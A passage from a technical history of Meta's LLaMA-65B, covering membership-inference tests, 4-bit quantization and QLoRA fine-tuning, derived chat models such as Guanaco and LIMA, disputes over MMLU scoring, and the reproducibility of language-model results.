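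The researchers tested the method on several models, including LLaMA-65B. They used Wikipedia articles about older events, which the models had probably seen, and articles about events too recent for the models to have seen. In pairs of one older and one newer article, the older article scored higher about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

However, old and new articles also mention different people and years, so a model may assign a recent text a low probability simply because its subject is recent. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested several such methods on EleutherAI's Pythia models. Pythia's training data is public, and its developers set part of it aside at random, so the researchers could compare seen and unseen texts of the same kind and period. In most settings the methods did barely better than chance. The same year, Das and colleagues showed that simple classifiers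 using only clues such as dates, without a language model, could beat the published methods on their own test sets.

These objections undermine most of the evidence that membership inference works on large models, though they don't prove that it is impossible. Cooper and colleagues, who depend on a related idea, write that it is very hard to get reliable answers about language models from even the strongest attacks. One likely reason is that a model trains on most of its text only about once, among more than a trillion tokens, and a single pass may leave almost no trace.

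LLaMA-65B is a poor model for settling the dispute. Outside researchers can identify many of the books it trained on from its published training recipe, but a fair test also needs similar texts that it certainly did not train on, and they can't pick those without the assembled data. For an author whose book can't be extracted from the model, the most reliable evidence is still the developer's disclosure. Meta disclosed LLaMA's training sources in the paper, but Llama 2's came out only through a lawsuit.

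## Compressing and retraining the model

The memorization tests use the weights as Meta trained them. Other experiments change them, either by rounding them so the model fits on cheaper hardware or by training the model further. This work allowed people who could not have run LLaMA-65B in its original form to take part in the research, and it produced some of the best evidence on the 65B model itself.

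### How much memory the model needs

LLaMA-65B's 65.3 billion weights take up about 131 GB at 16 bits each, so they need at least two A100 chips. At 4 bits each, they take up about 33 GB and fit on one 48 GB workstation card or in the memory of a 64 GB laptop.

A running model also stores the attention keys and values of every token so far. For LLaMA-65B, that means 2 × 80 × 8,192 numbers per token, or 2.6 MB at two bytes each. A text of 2,048 tokens, the longest Meta designed it for, needs 5.4 GB, and a server needs that much for each such text it handles at once.

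Training takes far more memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory for ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA-65B at more than 780 GB, which ten A100s would barely hold. That is about 12 bytes per weight. The 12 bytes would cover two for the weight, two for its gradient (which the training program uses to decide how to change the weight) and eight for two running averages that the usual training algorithm keeps.

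### Rounding weights to four bits

Four bits can represent 16 different values. In a simple form of quantization, a program takes a block of weights and multiplies them all by a scale c that turns the largest into 7 or −7. It then rounds each weight w to a whole number q:

q = round(c × w), with c = 7 / max |w|.

When the model runs, the program divides each q by c to get an approximate weight back. In a block of four weights where the largest is −0.35, c is 20:

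| Original weight | Multiplied by 20 | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.05 |
| −0.11 | −2.2 | −2 | −0.10 |
| 0.24 | 4.8 | 5 | 0.25 |
| −0.35 | −7.0 | −7 | −0.35 |

If the block also contained an outlier weight of 3.5, c would fall to 2. The first three weights would come back as 0 and the fourth as −0.5, so one large weight would erase most of the information in its neighbours. Small blocks limit how many weights an outlier can affect, but each block has to store its own c. A 32-bit c for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings LLaMA-65B to 36.7 GB.

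Plain rounding also ignores how the model uses each weight. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, try to preserve the output of each matrix instead. They run sample texts through the model, record the inputs X to a matrix W, and look for a rounded matrix Ŵ that makes

‖WX − ŴX‖²

as small as possible. The program rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it has not yet reached to compensate for the error.

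For example, suppose two weights are both 0.24, their inputs are always 1, and the allowed values are 0.1 apart. The original output is 0.48, and plain rounding gives 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.2 and adds the missing 0.04 to the second, which becomes 0.28 and rounds to 0.3. The output is then 0.5, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02.

An earlier version of the method chose a separate rounding order for each row of the matrix. Frantar and colleagues found that using one order for all rows works almost as well and cuts the computation for an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix by a factor of about 8,192. They could compress a 175-billion-weight model in about four hours on one chip. They tested the method on OPT and BLOOM, four months before Meta announced LLaMA.

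### How much quality the rounding costs

Other groups soon applied GPTQ to LLaMA-65B and tried to improve on it. *SpQR* (2023) describes a method that keeps the weights most sensitive to rounding, fewer than 1% of the total, at 16 bits. The method in *AWQ* (2023) measures how large each input to a matrix usually is and protects the weights that multiply the largest ones. *OmniQuant* (2023) includes a test of plain rounding to two bits. All three give perplexity on the same Wikipedia text, where lower is better:

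| Version of LLaMA-65B | Bits per weight | Perplexity | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 3.53 | all three |
| SpQR | 4.71 | 3.57 | *SpQR* |
| AWQ, blocks of 128 | 4 | 3.62 | *AWQ* |
| GPTQ, blocks of 128 | 4 | 3.66 | *AWQ* |
| GPTQ | 4 | 3.83 | *SpQR* |
| Plain rounding | 4 | 3.87 | *SpQR* |
| AWQ, blocks of 128 | 3 | 3.95 | *AWQ* |
| GPTQ, blocks of 128 | 3 | 4.17 | *AWQ* |
| Plain rounding | 2 | about 22,000 | *OmniQuant* |

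The bit counts for the versions with blocks of 128 leave out the small amount of memory the scales use. At 16 bits, the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA has a perplexity of 4.10 and takes up about 65 GB. The 65B model at 4 bits predicts text better in half the memory, even with plain rounding, so the larger model, compressed, was the better choice for someone with a single chip.

GPTQ's advantage over plain rounding is small on the 65B model. It is larger on LLaMA-7B, where GPTQ scores 6.13 and plain rounding 6.43 (lower is better). But *AWQ* reports that with blocks of 128, GPTQ did worse than plain rounding on the 7B model, 6.22 against 5.96. A compression method's ranking on a small model is therefore a poor guide to its ranking on a large one.

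The Wikipedia test may exaggerate the loss. 4-bit GPTQ raises LLaMA-65B's perplexity by 8.5% on Wikipedia but only 2.3% on Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, according to the figures in *SpQR*. Meta trained the model on Wikipedia about two and a half times, so some of its low perplexity there probably comes from memorization, and rounding may damage memorized passages more than general ability. This is a guess, but anyone measuring memorization on a compressed copy would need to check it. The *SpQR* team tested only perplexity and accuracy on standard tasks, and left the quality of longer generated text for later work.

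### LLaMA on home computers

On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program whose stated main goal was to run LLaMA at 4 bits on a MacBook. Two days later, a user was loading the 65B model with it. *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* describes an early success with the two smallest models. Justine (2023) described a change that let llama.cpp use the weights without first copying them, and reported that someone had run LLaMA-13B on an old Android phone.

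TheBloke's *LLaMA-65B-GGUF* offers twelve compressed copies of the 65B model for llama.cpp, from 27 to 69 GB. The actual number of bits per weight can be higher than the number in a copy's name. The simplest 4-bit copy, at 36.8 GB, works out at 4.5 bits per weight, and the 2-bit copy works out at 3.3.

The llama.cpp project's closest quality measurements are for Llama 2 70B. According to its documentation page *perplexity* (2023), the simplest 4-bit format raised that model's perplexity by 3.6% and the 2-bit format by 8.8%. A newer 3-bit format, which TheBloke recommends over the simplest 4-bit one, raised it by 4.7%, so on these figures the newer format saves space but does not improve quality.

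LLaMA-65B ran slowly on home computers. In *A direct comparison between llama.cpp, AutoGPTQ, ExLlama, and transformers perplexities*, oobabooga got one or two tokens a second. The computer must read nearly all the weights from memory to write each token, which takes longer than the arithmetic. A desktop computer that reads 50 GB a second can read a 36.8 GB model about 1.4 times a second. Reading a prompt is much faster because the computer can process many tokens for each pass over the weights. *AWQ* reports that LLaMA-7B on a gaming card took 10 milliseconds to read a 200-token prompt and 310 milliseconds to write 20 tokens. Home computers were therefore more practical for scoring existing text than for generating long answers.

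### The energy used to answer

In *From Words to Watts*, Samsi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how much electricity the uncompressed LLaMA-65B uses. They ran 4,096 instructions and 4,096 school mathematics problems through the model on 8, 16 and 32 Nvidia V100s, older chips with 32 GB of memory each. The chips used about 3 to 4 joules per token of output, so a 250-token answer takes up to 1,000 joules, or a little under 0.3 watt-hours. Spreading the model over more chips generally raised the energy per token.

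These figures cover only the chips, not the processors, cooling or network. Samsi and colleagues processed at least 64 prompts at a time, so the energy used to read the weights was shared across many answers. Running one prompt at a time would probably use more energy per token.

They also limited the power of four A100s. Lowering the limit from 250 to 175 watts per chip cut total energy by 23% and made the run only 7% longer. At 150 watts, the energy saving grew to about 34%, but the run took nearly 20% longer. Outside researchers could do this experiment because they ran the model on their own hardware, where they could measure its power use as well as its speed. Customers of a closed model can measure only the speed.

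### Training two thin matrices

Rounding makes a model small enough to run, but fine-tuning would still need gradients and running averages for all 65 billion weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. It leaves each original matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it. For inputs X, the output becomes

Y = XW + s X L₁L₂,

where s is a fixed number. If W has h rows and o columns, L₁ has h rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and o columns. Their product is the same shape as W, so it can change any entry of W, but all the changes have to follow at most r independent patterns. This limit, r, is called the rank.

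For an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix and a rank of 64, the two thin matrices have 2 × 8,192 × 64 = 1,048,576 numbers in total. The full matrix has 67,108,864, or 64 times as many. If every attention and feed-forward matrix in LLaMA-65B has its own pair, the pairs contain about 800 million trained numbers, equal to 1.2% of the model's size. At two bytes each, they make a 1.6 GB file, which researchers can share without passing on Meta's weights.

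Dettmers and colleagues tested these settings on LLaMA-7B. Attaching pairs only to the query and value matrices, the usual practice, did not match full fine-tuning. Attaching them to every matrix did, and changing the rank between 8 and 256 made no visible difference.

### Fine-tuning on one 48 GB chip

QLoRA, the method of Dettmers and colleagues, combines the two ideas. It stores the original weights at 4 bits and trains the thin matrices at 16 bits. The program converts each original matrix back to 16 bits when it uses that matrix in a calculation. Training passes gradients through the original weights to reach the thin matrices, but updates only the thin matrices. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-65B this way on a single 48 GB chip in 24 hours.

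Two other techniques helped it fit in the chip's memory. The program quantizes the scales as well as the weights, which reduces the scales' size from 0.5 to 0.127 bits per weight and saves about 3 GB. If the chip runs out of memory while processing a long text, the program temporarily moves the running averages to the computer's main memory.

QLoRA also spaces its 16 values unevenly. If weights follow a bell curve, most lie near zero, and evenly spaced values would put too many at the ends, where there are few weights. Dettmers and colleagues therefore designed a format, NormalFloat, in which each value stands for about the same number of weights from a bell curve. On a scale from −1 to 1, the first value above zero is 0.08, while the last two are 0.72 and 1.

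To check the assumption, they applied the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard test for a bell curve, to each unit's weights in LLaMA-7B. At the 5% level, the test should wrongly reject about 5% of units even if all of them were perfectly normal. It rejected 7.5%. The bell curve is therefore a good approximation for most of that model, and a close approximation is enough for compression. The team attributes the exceptions to outlier weights or to the test's poor accuracy on large samples. They did not run the test on the 65B model.

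On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, LLaMA-65B did as well after 4-bit fine-tuning with QLoRA as after 16-bit LoRA. Both versions scored 61.8% with one set of training examples, and the 4-bit version scored slightly higher with another, 63.9% to 62.5%. Dettmers and colleagues did not compare either method with full fine-tuning at this size because it cost too much, so their claim that QLoRA loses nothing is based on models of up to 3 billion weights and LLaMA-7B.

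### Alpaca, Vicuna and Guanaco

Cheap fine-tuning mattered because LLaMA was a base model and people wanted a model that followed instructions. In March 2023 a group at Stanford released Alpaca, a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on about 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had generated. Vicuna, released at the end of the month, was a LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Its developers said it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

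In May, Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to make Guanaco, in four sizes up to 65B. They trained it on 9,209 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote under rules forbidding the use of GPT models. GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, and Guanaco-65B got 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. The team's 65B version of Alpaca got 70.7%.

The 99.3% score is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer it saw first, giving Guanaco-65B 101.9% when its answer came first and 96.7% when it came second, and the margin of error was 4.4 points. Human raters ranked Guanaco-65B above ChatGPT on the same 80 questions, but they ranked Guanaco-7B above the 33B version, which suggests that there were too few questions or that the raters were judging something other than ability. On a larger set of 953 questions, GPT-4 put ChatGPT slightly ahead. Guanaco-65B also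 had obvious weaknesses. When asked to factorize 1,833, it wrongly called the number prime and then gave an incorrect factorization.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how few examples would turn LLaMA-65B into a useful assistant. They trained it on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for stories, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the text Meta had trained the model on. They updated all the weights and used no human ratings in training.

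For each of 300 test prompts, crowd workers saw LIMA's answer beside another model's and chose the better one or called it a tie. The workers preferred LIMA or saw no difference in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4 in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA did better than a 65B Alpaca that the team had trained on 52 times as many examples.

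Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge in its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The comparison with Alpaca supports the narrower point that carefully prepared examples can beat a much larger set of machine-written ones. Their separate tests of quality and variety also support this point, but used LLaMA-7B with ChatGPT as the judge. The test prompts may also have favored LIMA, because team members wrote 230 of them and had been in contact with colleagues who wrote training examples.

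After training on a thousand examples, the model still gave some poor and unsafe answers. The researchers checked 50 of its answers and rated half excellent and six as failures. Only 13 of the training examples showed the model declining a harmful request. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

### Did these models copy only the style?

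In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) challenged the idea that fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers could make them match it. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of these answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were impressed at first, but then tested the models on questions with known answers.

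On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, LLaMA-13B scored 20 before it was fine-tuned to imitate ChatGPT and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Its style changed much more. When ChatGPT's answer contained a list, LLaMA's did too 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% after, close to the 83% rate at which ChatGPT repeated a list when asked the same question twice. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers had mistaken confident, well-organized answers for correct ones, and that open models needed better original training more than imitation.

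They never tested the 65B model, but the QLoRA results fit their argument. LLaMA-65B scored 63.4% on MMLU without fine-tuning, 62.5% with Alpaca's examples and 62.2% as Guanaco. Only one of eight training sets raised the score, to 63.9%, and the model trained on that set got just 48.4% of ChatGPT's score when tested as a chatbot. Measuring preference is clearly different from measuring knowledge. The objection also weakens LIMA's comparisons, which relied on crowd workers' preferences too, though LIMA itself hypothesizes that fine-tuning adds little knowledge.

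Several findings qualify the critique. Imitation worked much better with a narrow target. Training on 6,000 synthetic examples in the style of Natural Questions raised LLaMA-13B's score from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT. Copying style can also be useful, since the imitation models produced less toxic text as they learned to decline some requests, as ChatGPT does. Guanaco and LIMA showed that training mostly on human-written examples could produce a popular chatbot. Gudibande and colleagues also note that ChatGPT may have trained on the test questions, and that they tried neither reinforcement learning nor more selective ways of collecting answers. Their results count against broad, cheap imitation of a much stronger model, but are weaker evidence against narrower or more expensive attempts.

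### Who took part

Universities did much of this work. Dettmers and colleagues were all at the University of Washington, Gudibande and colleagues were at Berkeley, and Samsi and colleagues were at MIT, New York University and Northeastern. Frantar and colleagues came from two European research institutes and a company, Neural Magic. LIMA came mostly from Meta, which would have had the 65B model without any public release. These papers are too few to show what share of LLaMA research was academic, but university groups did work directly on the largest model. Compression made this easier; the *SpQR* team compressed the 65B model in about four and a half hours on one A100.

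Hobbyists also contributed. Neko-Institute-of-Science published *LLaMA-65B-4bit-32g*, a 4-bit copy with a perplexity of 3.61, about as good as AWQ's best 4-bit result, and ran it on one 48 GB card. The number of derived models grew quickly. Dettmers and colleagues alone trained more than 1,000 models for their experiments and released 32 fine-tuned versions of LLaMA. llama.cpp, which now runs many other model families, had more than 109,000 GitHub stars by May 2026, a rough sign of interest.

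The 65B model has become a niche interest. TheBloke's page showed 168 downloads in a month in mid-2026. That count excludes other copies and everyone who downloaded the model in 2023, and it doesn't show how many of the users were researchers. *LLaMA 1 65B GGUF* offers a fresh conversion because the original files are in an outdated format that is hard to use with current tools. To keep a model usable after its weights are released, someone also has to maintain software that can read them.

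### What researchers use now

No single model has taken LLaMA's place. Among recent compression papers, *AWP* (2025) uses Llama-3.1-8B, *TTQ* (2026) uses Gemma 3 and Qwen3, part of Alibaba's Qwen family of open-weight models, and *AAAC* (2026) uses Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 models of 1 to 9 billion weights. Much of the 2026 work on reading weights and activations also uses Qwen models. Most of these models are much smaller than LLaMA-65B, though they are several years newer.

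These methods have stayed in use longer than LLaMA-65B itself. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) applies QLoRA to a model from the French company Mistral to predict what proteins do. Four bits also remains a practical target for compression. The new method in *AWP* gives Llama-3.1-8B a perplexity of 6.55 at 4 bits and 8.06 at 3 bits, but every method tested fails at 2 bits.

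Even when compressed, the largest open models no longer fit on a single chip. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, takes up about 1,560 GB at 8 bits, according to *Kimi K3 GGUF*. A version in a format labelled as 1-bit still takes up 594 GB, more than seven 80 GB chips can hold, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text is 1.88 instead of 1.35. In 2023 a university group could retrain the largest LLaMA on one 48 GB card, which can hold less than a tenth of this compressed version of Kimi K3.

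## Repeating published measurements

Repeating a published result can mean getting the same output from the same prompt, getting the same score on a benchmark, or training the same model again. To repeat a benchmark score, a researcher needs the weights and the test program, and can usually get very close to the published number. Getting identical text also requires matching software and hardware, because tiny rounding differences can change a word. The weights don't contain the data or code used to produce them, so a researcher retraining the model can use them only for comparison with the new one.

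In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) conclude that open weights are enough to reliably test what a model does and to compare models. They accept closed models for the narrower purpose of proving that something is possible, as when whole books were extracted from commercial models. LLaMA-65B is a good test of the case for open weights because in 2023 two organisations published very different scores for it on the same benchmark.

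### Two scores for one model

Touvron and colleagues reported that LLaMA-65B answered 63.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. A few months later, the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, listed a far lower score for the model. On the leaderboard's version of the test, LLaMA-65B did worse than Falcon-40B, a smaller model from Abu Dhabi.

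The cause was the program that gave the test, as Hugging Face explained in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. Meta had adapted code from the Berkeley group that created MMLU. The leaderboard used the Harness, a testing program from EleutherAI, and Stanford had a third program, HELM. Hugging Face ran all three on the same models:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
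|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-33B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9% | 27.5% | 34.0% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

For LLaMA-65B, the original code and HELM gave scores within 0.3 points of Meta's figure, while the Harness gave a score about 15 points lower. All three programs showed the model five solved examples before each question, but their prompts differed slightly. The Harness, for instance, left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices" above the answers. The programs differed more in what they counted as the model's answer.

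### Comparing letters and comparing sentences

One MMLU question asks how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, and the correct answer is A. The prompt lists all four answers and ends with "Answer:". Suppose the model then gives the four letters the probabilities in the table below, which leaves 16% for other tokens. Suppose also that each word of an answer is one token, and that after writing a letter, the model gives each word of the matching answer a probability of 90%. The answers come from MMLU, but these probabilities are invented.

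| Answer | Letter alone | Words after the letter | Letter and words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism | 36% | 12 | 0.36 × 0.9¹² = 10.2% |
| B. It created anger at the United States for exaggerating the crisis | 10% | 11 | 0.10 × 0.9¹¹ = 3.1% |
| C. It increased support for American global leadership under President Obama | 10% | 10 | 0.10 × 0.9¹⁰ = 3.5% |
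| D. It reduced global use of the US dollar | 28% | 8 | 0.28 × 0.9⁸ = 12.1% |

The original code compares the probabilities of only the four letters, so it picks A and marks the model right. HELM takes the model's most likely token from the whole vocabulary, which here is also A. If the model had given 40% to an unrelated word, HELM would have marked it wrong, but the original code would still have marked it right. The January 2023 Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and text. It would pick D, mainly because D is four words shorter, and mark the model wrong.

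Testers can correct for length by dividing the logarithm of each answer's probability by the number of tokens in the answer. In this example, that correction would make A the selected answer again. The Harness score would still not be comparable with Meta's, because the wording of each answer would continue to affect the result.

Comparing whole answers instead of answer letters lowered the scores of the stronger LLaMA models and raised those of the weakest models in the table. GPT-NeoX scored barely above chance when choosing a letter and seven points higher with whole answers. It may assign the right answer a relatively high probability without being able to connect it to a letter.

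Meta's paper lists GPT-NeoX at 33.6%, which is close to its Harness score but far from the 26.2% it gets with the code Meta adapted, so the paper probably compares scores from two different methods. LLaMA-65B scores higher than GPT-NeoX whichever program runs the test, but its lead ranges from 15.5 to 38.1 points.

Leaderboard users had meanwhile found another fault. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a public Hugging Face discussion thread, one user reported that the leaderboard ran an old version of the Harness that handled LLaMA's tokens wrongly. The user wrote that a later version raised the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average and put LLaMA-65B at 63.7%. The Harness developers also rewrote their MMLU test to follow the original code. Nobody in the thread separated the effects of the two changes, but an average gain of five points would not close a 15-point gap,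 so the scoring method probably mattered more. Hugging Face then corrected the leaderboard.

### Why outsiders could settle it

Hugging Face could run the same LLaMA-65B that Meta had tested, so the difference had to come from how the model was tested. The original code and the Harness need the probabilities of particular tokens, which many closed services don't return. HELM's method needs only the text the model generates and would work on a closed model. But if two testers got different scores from a closed model, they would have to consider whether the company had changed it between their tests.

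Besides the weights, it helped that all three test programs were public and that Hugging Face named the exact version of each. Members of the LLaMA team also answered Hugging Face's questions.

Developers kept publishing MMLU scores that were hard to compare. Google compared a Gemini Ultra score obtained by sampling 32 chains of reasoning per question with a GPT-4 score obtained from ordinary five-example prompts. In response to such practices, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported results from one standard set of prompts and published every prompt and prediction. By then MMLU was becoming too easy a test to distinguish between the best models. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the company replaced its leaderboard in 2024 because models had reached baseline human scores on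 MMLU and other tests, and some seemed to have been trained on the questions.

### Scores that depended on outside services

Two other results in Meta's paper are much harder to repeat. To measure toxicity, Touvron and colleagues had the LLaMA models continue about 100,000 prompts and sent the text to Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that rates toxicity from 0 to 1. LLaMA-65B averaged 0.128 and LLaMA-7B averaged 0.106. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, the 7B model's score fell to 0.081, but the 65B model's rose to 0.141.

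Touvron and colleagues concluded that toxicity increases with model size. They also warned that comparison with earlier models was difficult because they had no control over Perspective.

In February 2023, the month LLaMA was announced, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues ran the prompts in the RealToxicityPrompts data set through the Perspective API again for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 when the data set was published in 2020 to 11,676, although the text had not changed. The researchers also rescored the output of 37 models on Stanford's HELM benchmark, which was less than a year old. Thirteen models got a different score and 24 changed rank, including one OpenAI model that moved from 35th place to 23rd.

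Jigsaw had retrained its Perspective model without telling users about every update. Meta's comparison between its own four models is therefore more reliable than any comparison with other papers, provided that Meta scored all four at about the same time. A researcher with the weights can still generate LLaMA-65B's continuations, but can't obtain the early 2023 version of Perspective to score them.

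No version of Perspective will be available after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and argue that researchers should build and control such tools themselves. They also saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 data sets. These scores record how the service behaved, but they can't be used to rate new text.

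Meta's truthfulness scores are also hard to repeat. Touvron and colleagues reported that 57% of LLaMA-65B's answers on TruthfulQA were true and 53% were both true and informative. Two specially trained models on OpenAI's service judged the answers. According to Ai2, a non-profit research institute, OpenAI had taken down Curie, the model both judges were built on, by February 2024. Ai2 trained replacements from Llama 2 7B that anyone can download and keep, but it warns that they may not work on questions outside TruthfulQA.

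The replacement judges can't explain an older discrepancy. In the tests of DoLa, a decoding method that compares a model's early and late layers, unmodified LLaMA-65B gave true and informative answers 34.8% of the time, while Meta had reported 53%. The weights were the same, so the prompts, the generation settings or the judging must have differed. Outside researchers can still vary the prompts and settings, but they can't run the original judges.

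### Closed models that change or disappear

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 provided in March but left out in June, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to four.

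Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the study's first version, pointed out that the prime-number test had contained only primes. When the critics also tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June one almost always answered "composite", so neither version could tell the two apart. They made a similar objection to the study's programming test, which counted code as a failure if the model had added any explanation around it.

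The 84.0% comes from a later version of the study, in which Chen and colleagues included composites. Theirs were easier than the critics' because they drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even, while the critics excluded any number with a factor below 30. Without the request for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The evidence that GPT-4 lost mathematical ability is therefore weak, but its behaviour clearly changed, and a researcher who repeated a March experiment in June could have got a completely different result.

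Chen and colleagues released all their prompts and the models' replies. Other researchers can use these to check the analysis, but they can't rerun the whole experiment because OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, as Michaelov and colleagues note.

In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, its code-writing model. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. OpenAI replied that Codex had always been a free and limited trial, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. It also said researchers could apply to keep access for an unspecified period. The company hadn't promised to keep the model, but researchers could no longer check those papers without OpenAI's approval.

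OpenAI has removed more recent models from ChatGPT just as quickly. It removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after some users complained. It removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, along with several other models (OpenAI, 2026). It removed the GPT-5.1 models on 11 March, about four months after their release, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

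OpenAI said these models would remain available through its API. API access helps researchers who study the models, but is less useful to those who study ChatGPT itself. In the app, hidden instructions, filters and web search can all affect an answer, so an outsider can't tell whether a result comes from the model or from the rest of the app. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem.

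### Why identical weights can give different text

Running an open model on one's own hardware removes these problems, but it doesn't guarantee the same text each time, even when the program always chooses the most likely token.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Many models run in a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 + 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

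A graphics chip divides a long sum into pieces and adds them in an order that depends on the hardware and on the batch size, the number of texts it is processing at once. The order makes tiny differences to the result, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Once one word differs, the rest of the text can differ too.

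Yuan and colleagues tested four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The table shows the standard deviation of the accuracy across the 12:

| Model | AIME 2024, 16-bit | MATH-500, 16-bit | AIME 2024, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 1.04 points | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 1.59 points | 0 |
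| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0.83 points | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0.94 points | 0 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, which gives them more chances to diverge. AIME, a mathematics competition, has only 30 problems in this test, so each is worth 3.3 points and scores vary more than on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. Calculating in 32 bits removed nearly all the variation. Storing the weights at 32 bits would take twice the memory, so the team wrote a program that stores them at 16 bits and converts them to 32 for each calculation.

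MMLU scores should vary much less, at least when the program compares the probabilities of the answer letters at a single position, without having the model generate text. Meta's 63.4% and Hugging Face's 63.6% are consistent with this. A quantized copy may score differently because its weights are different numbers, so anyone reporting a score should say which copy they used.

Companies that host models process many customers' requests in the same batch, so the text one customer gets can depend on how many other people are using the service. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which identified this changing load as the main reason that hosted models give varying answers. When the company sent one prompt to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, it got 80 different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a random seed does not remove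 this source of variation, because the seed fixes only the choice of tokens.

The lab fixed this by rewriting the programs that do the chip's arithmetic so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built this into SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. vLLM, a rival program, has a similar setting, documented in *Batch Invariance*. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2026) extends the approach to models split across several chips, so that the results are identical however many chips share the work. Researchers with open weights can use these tools now, though they usually slow the model down, while customers of a closed model have to wait for the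 company to use them.

### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

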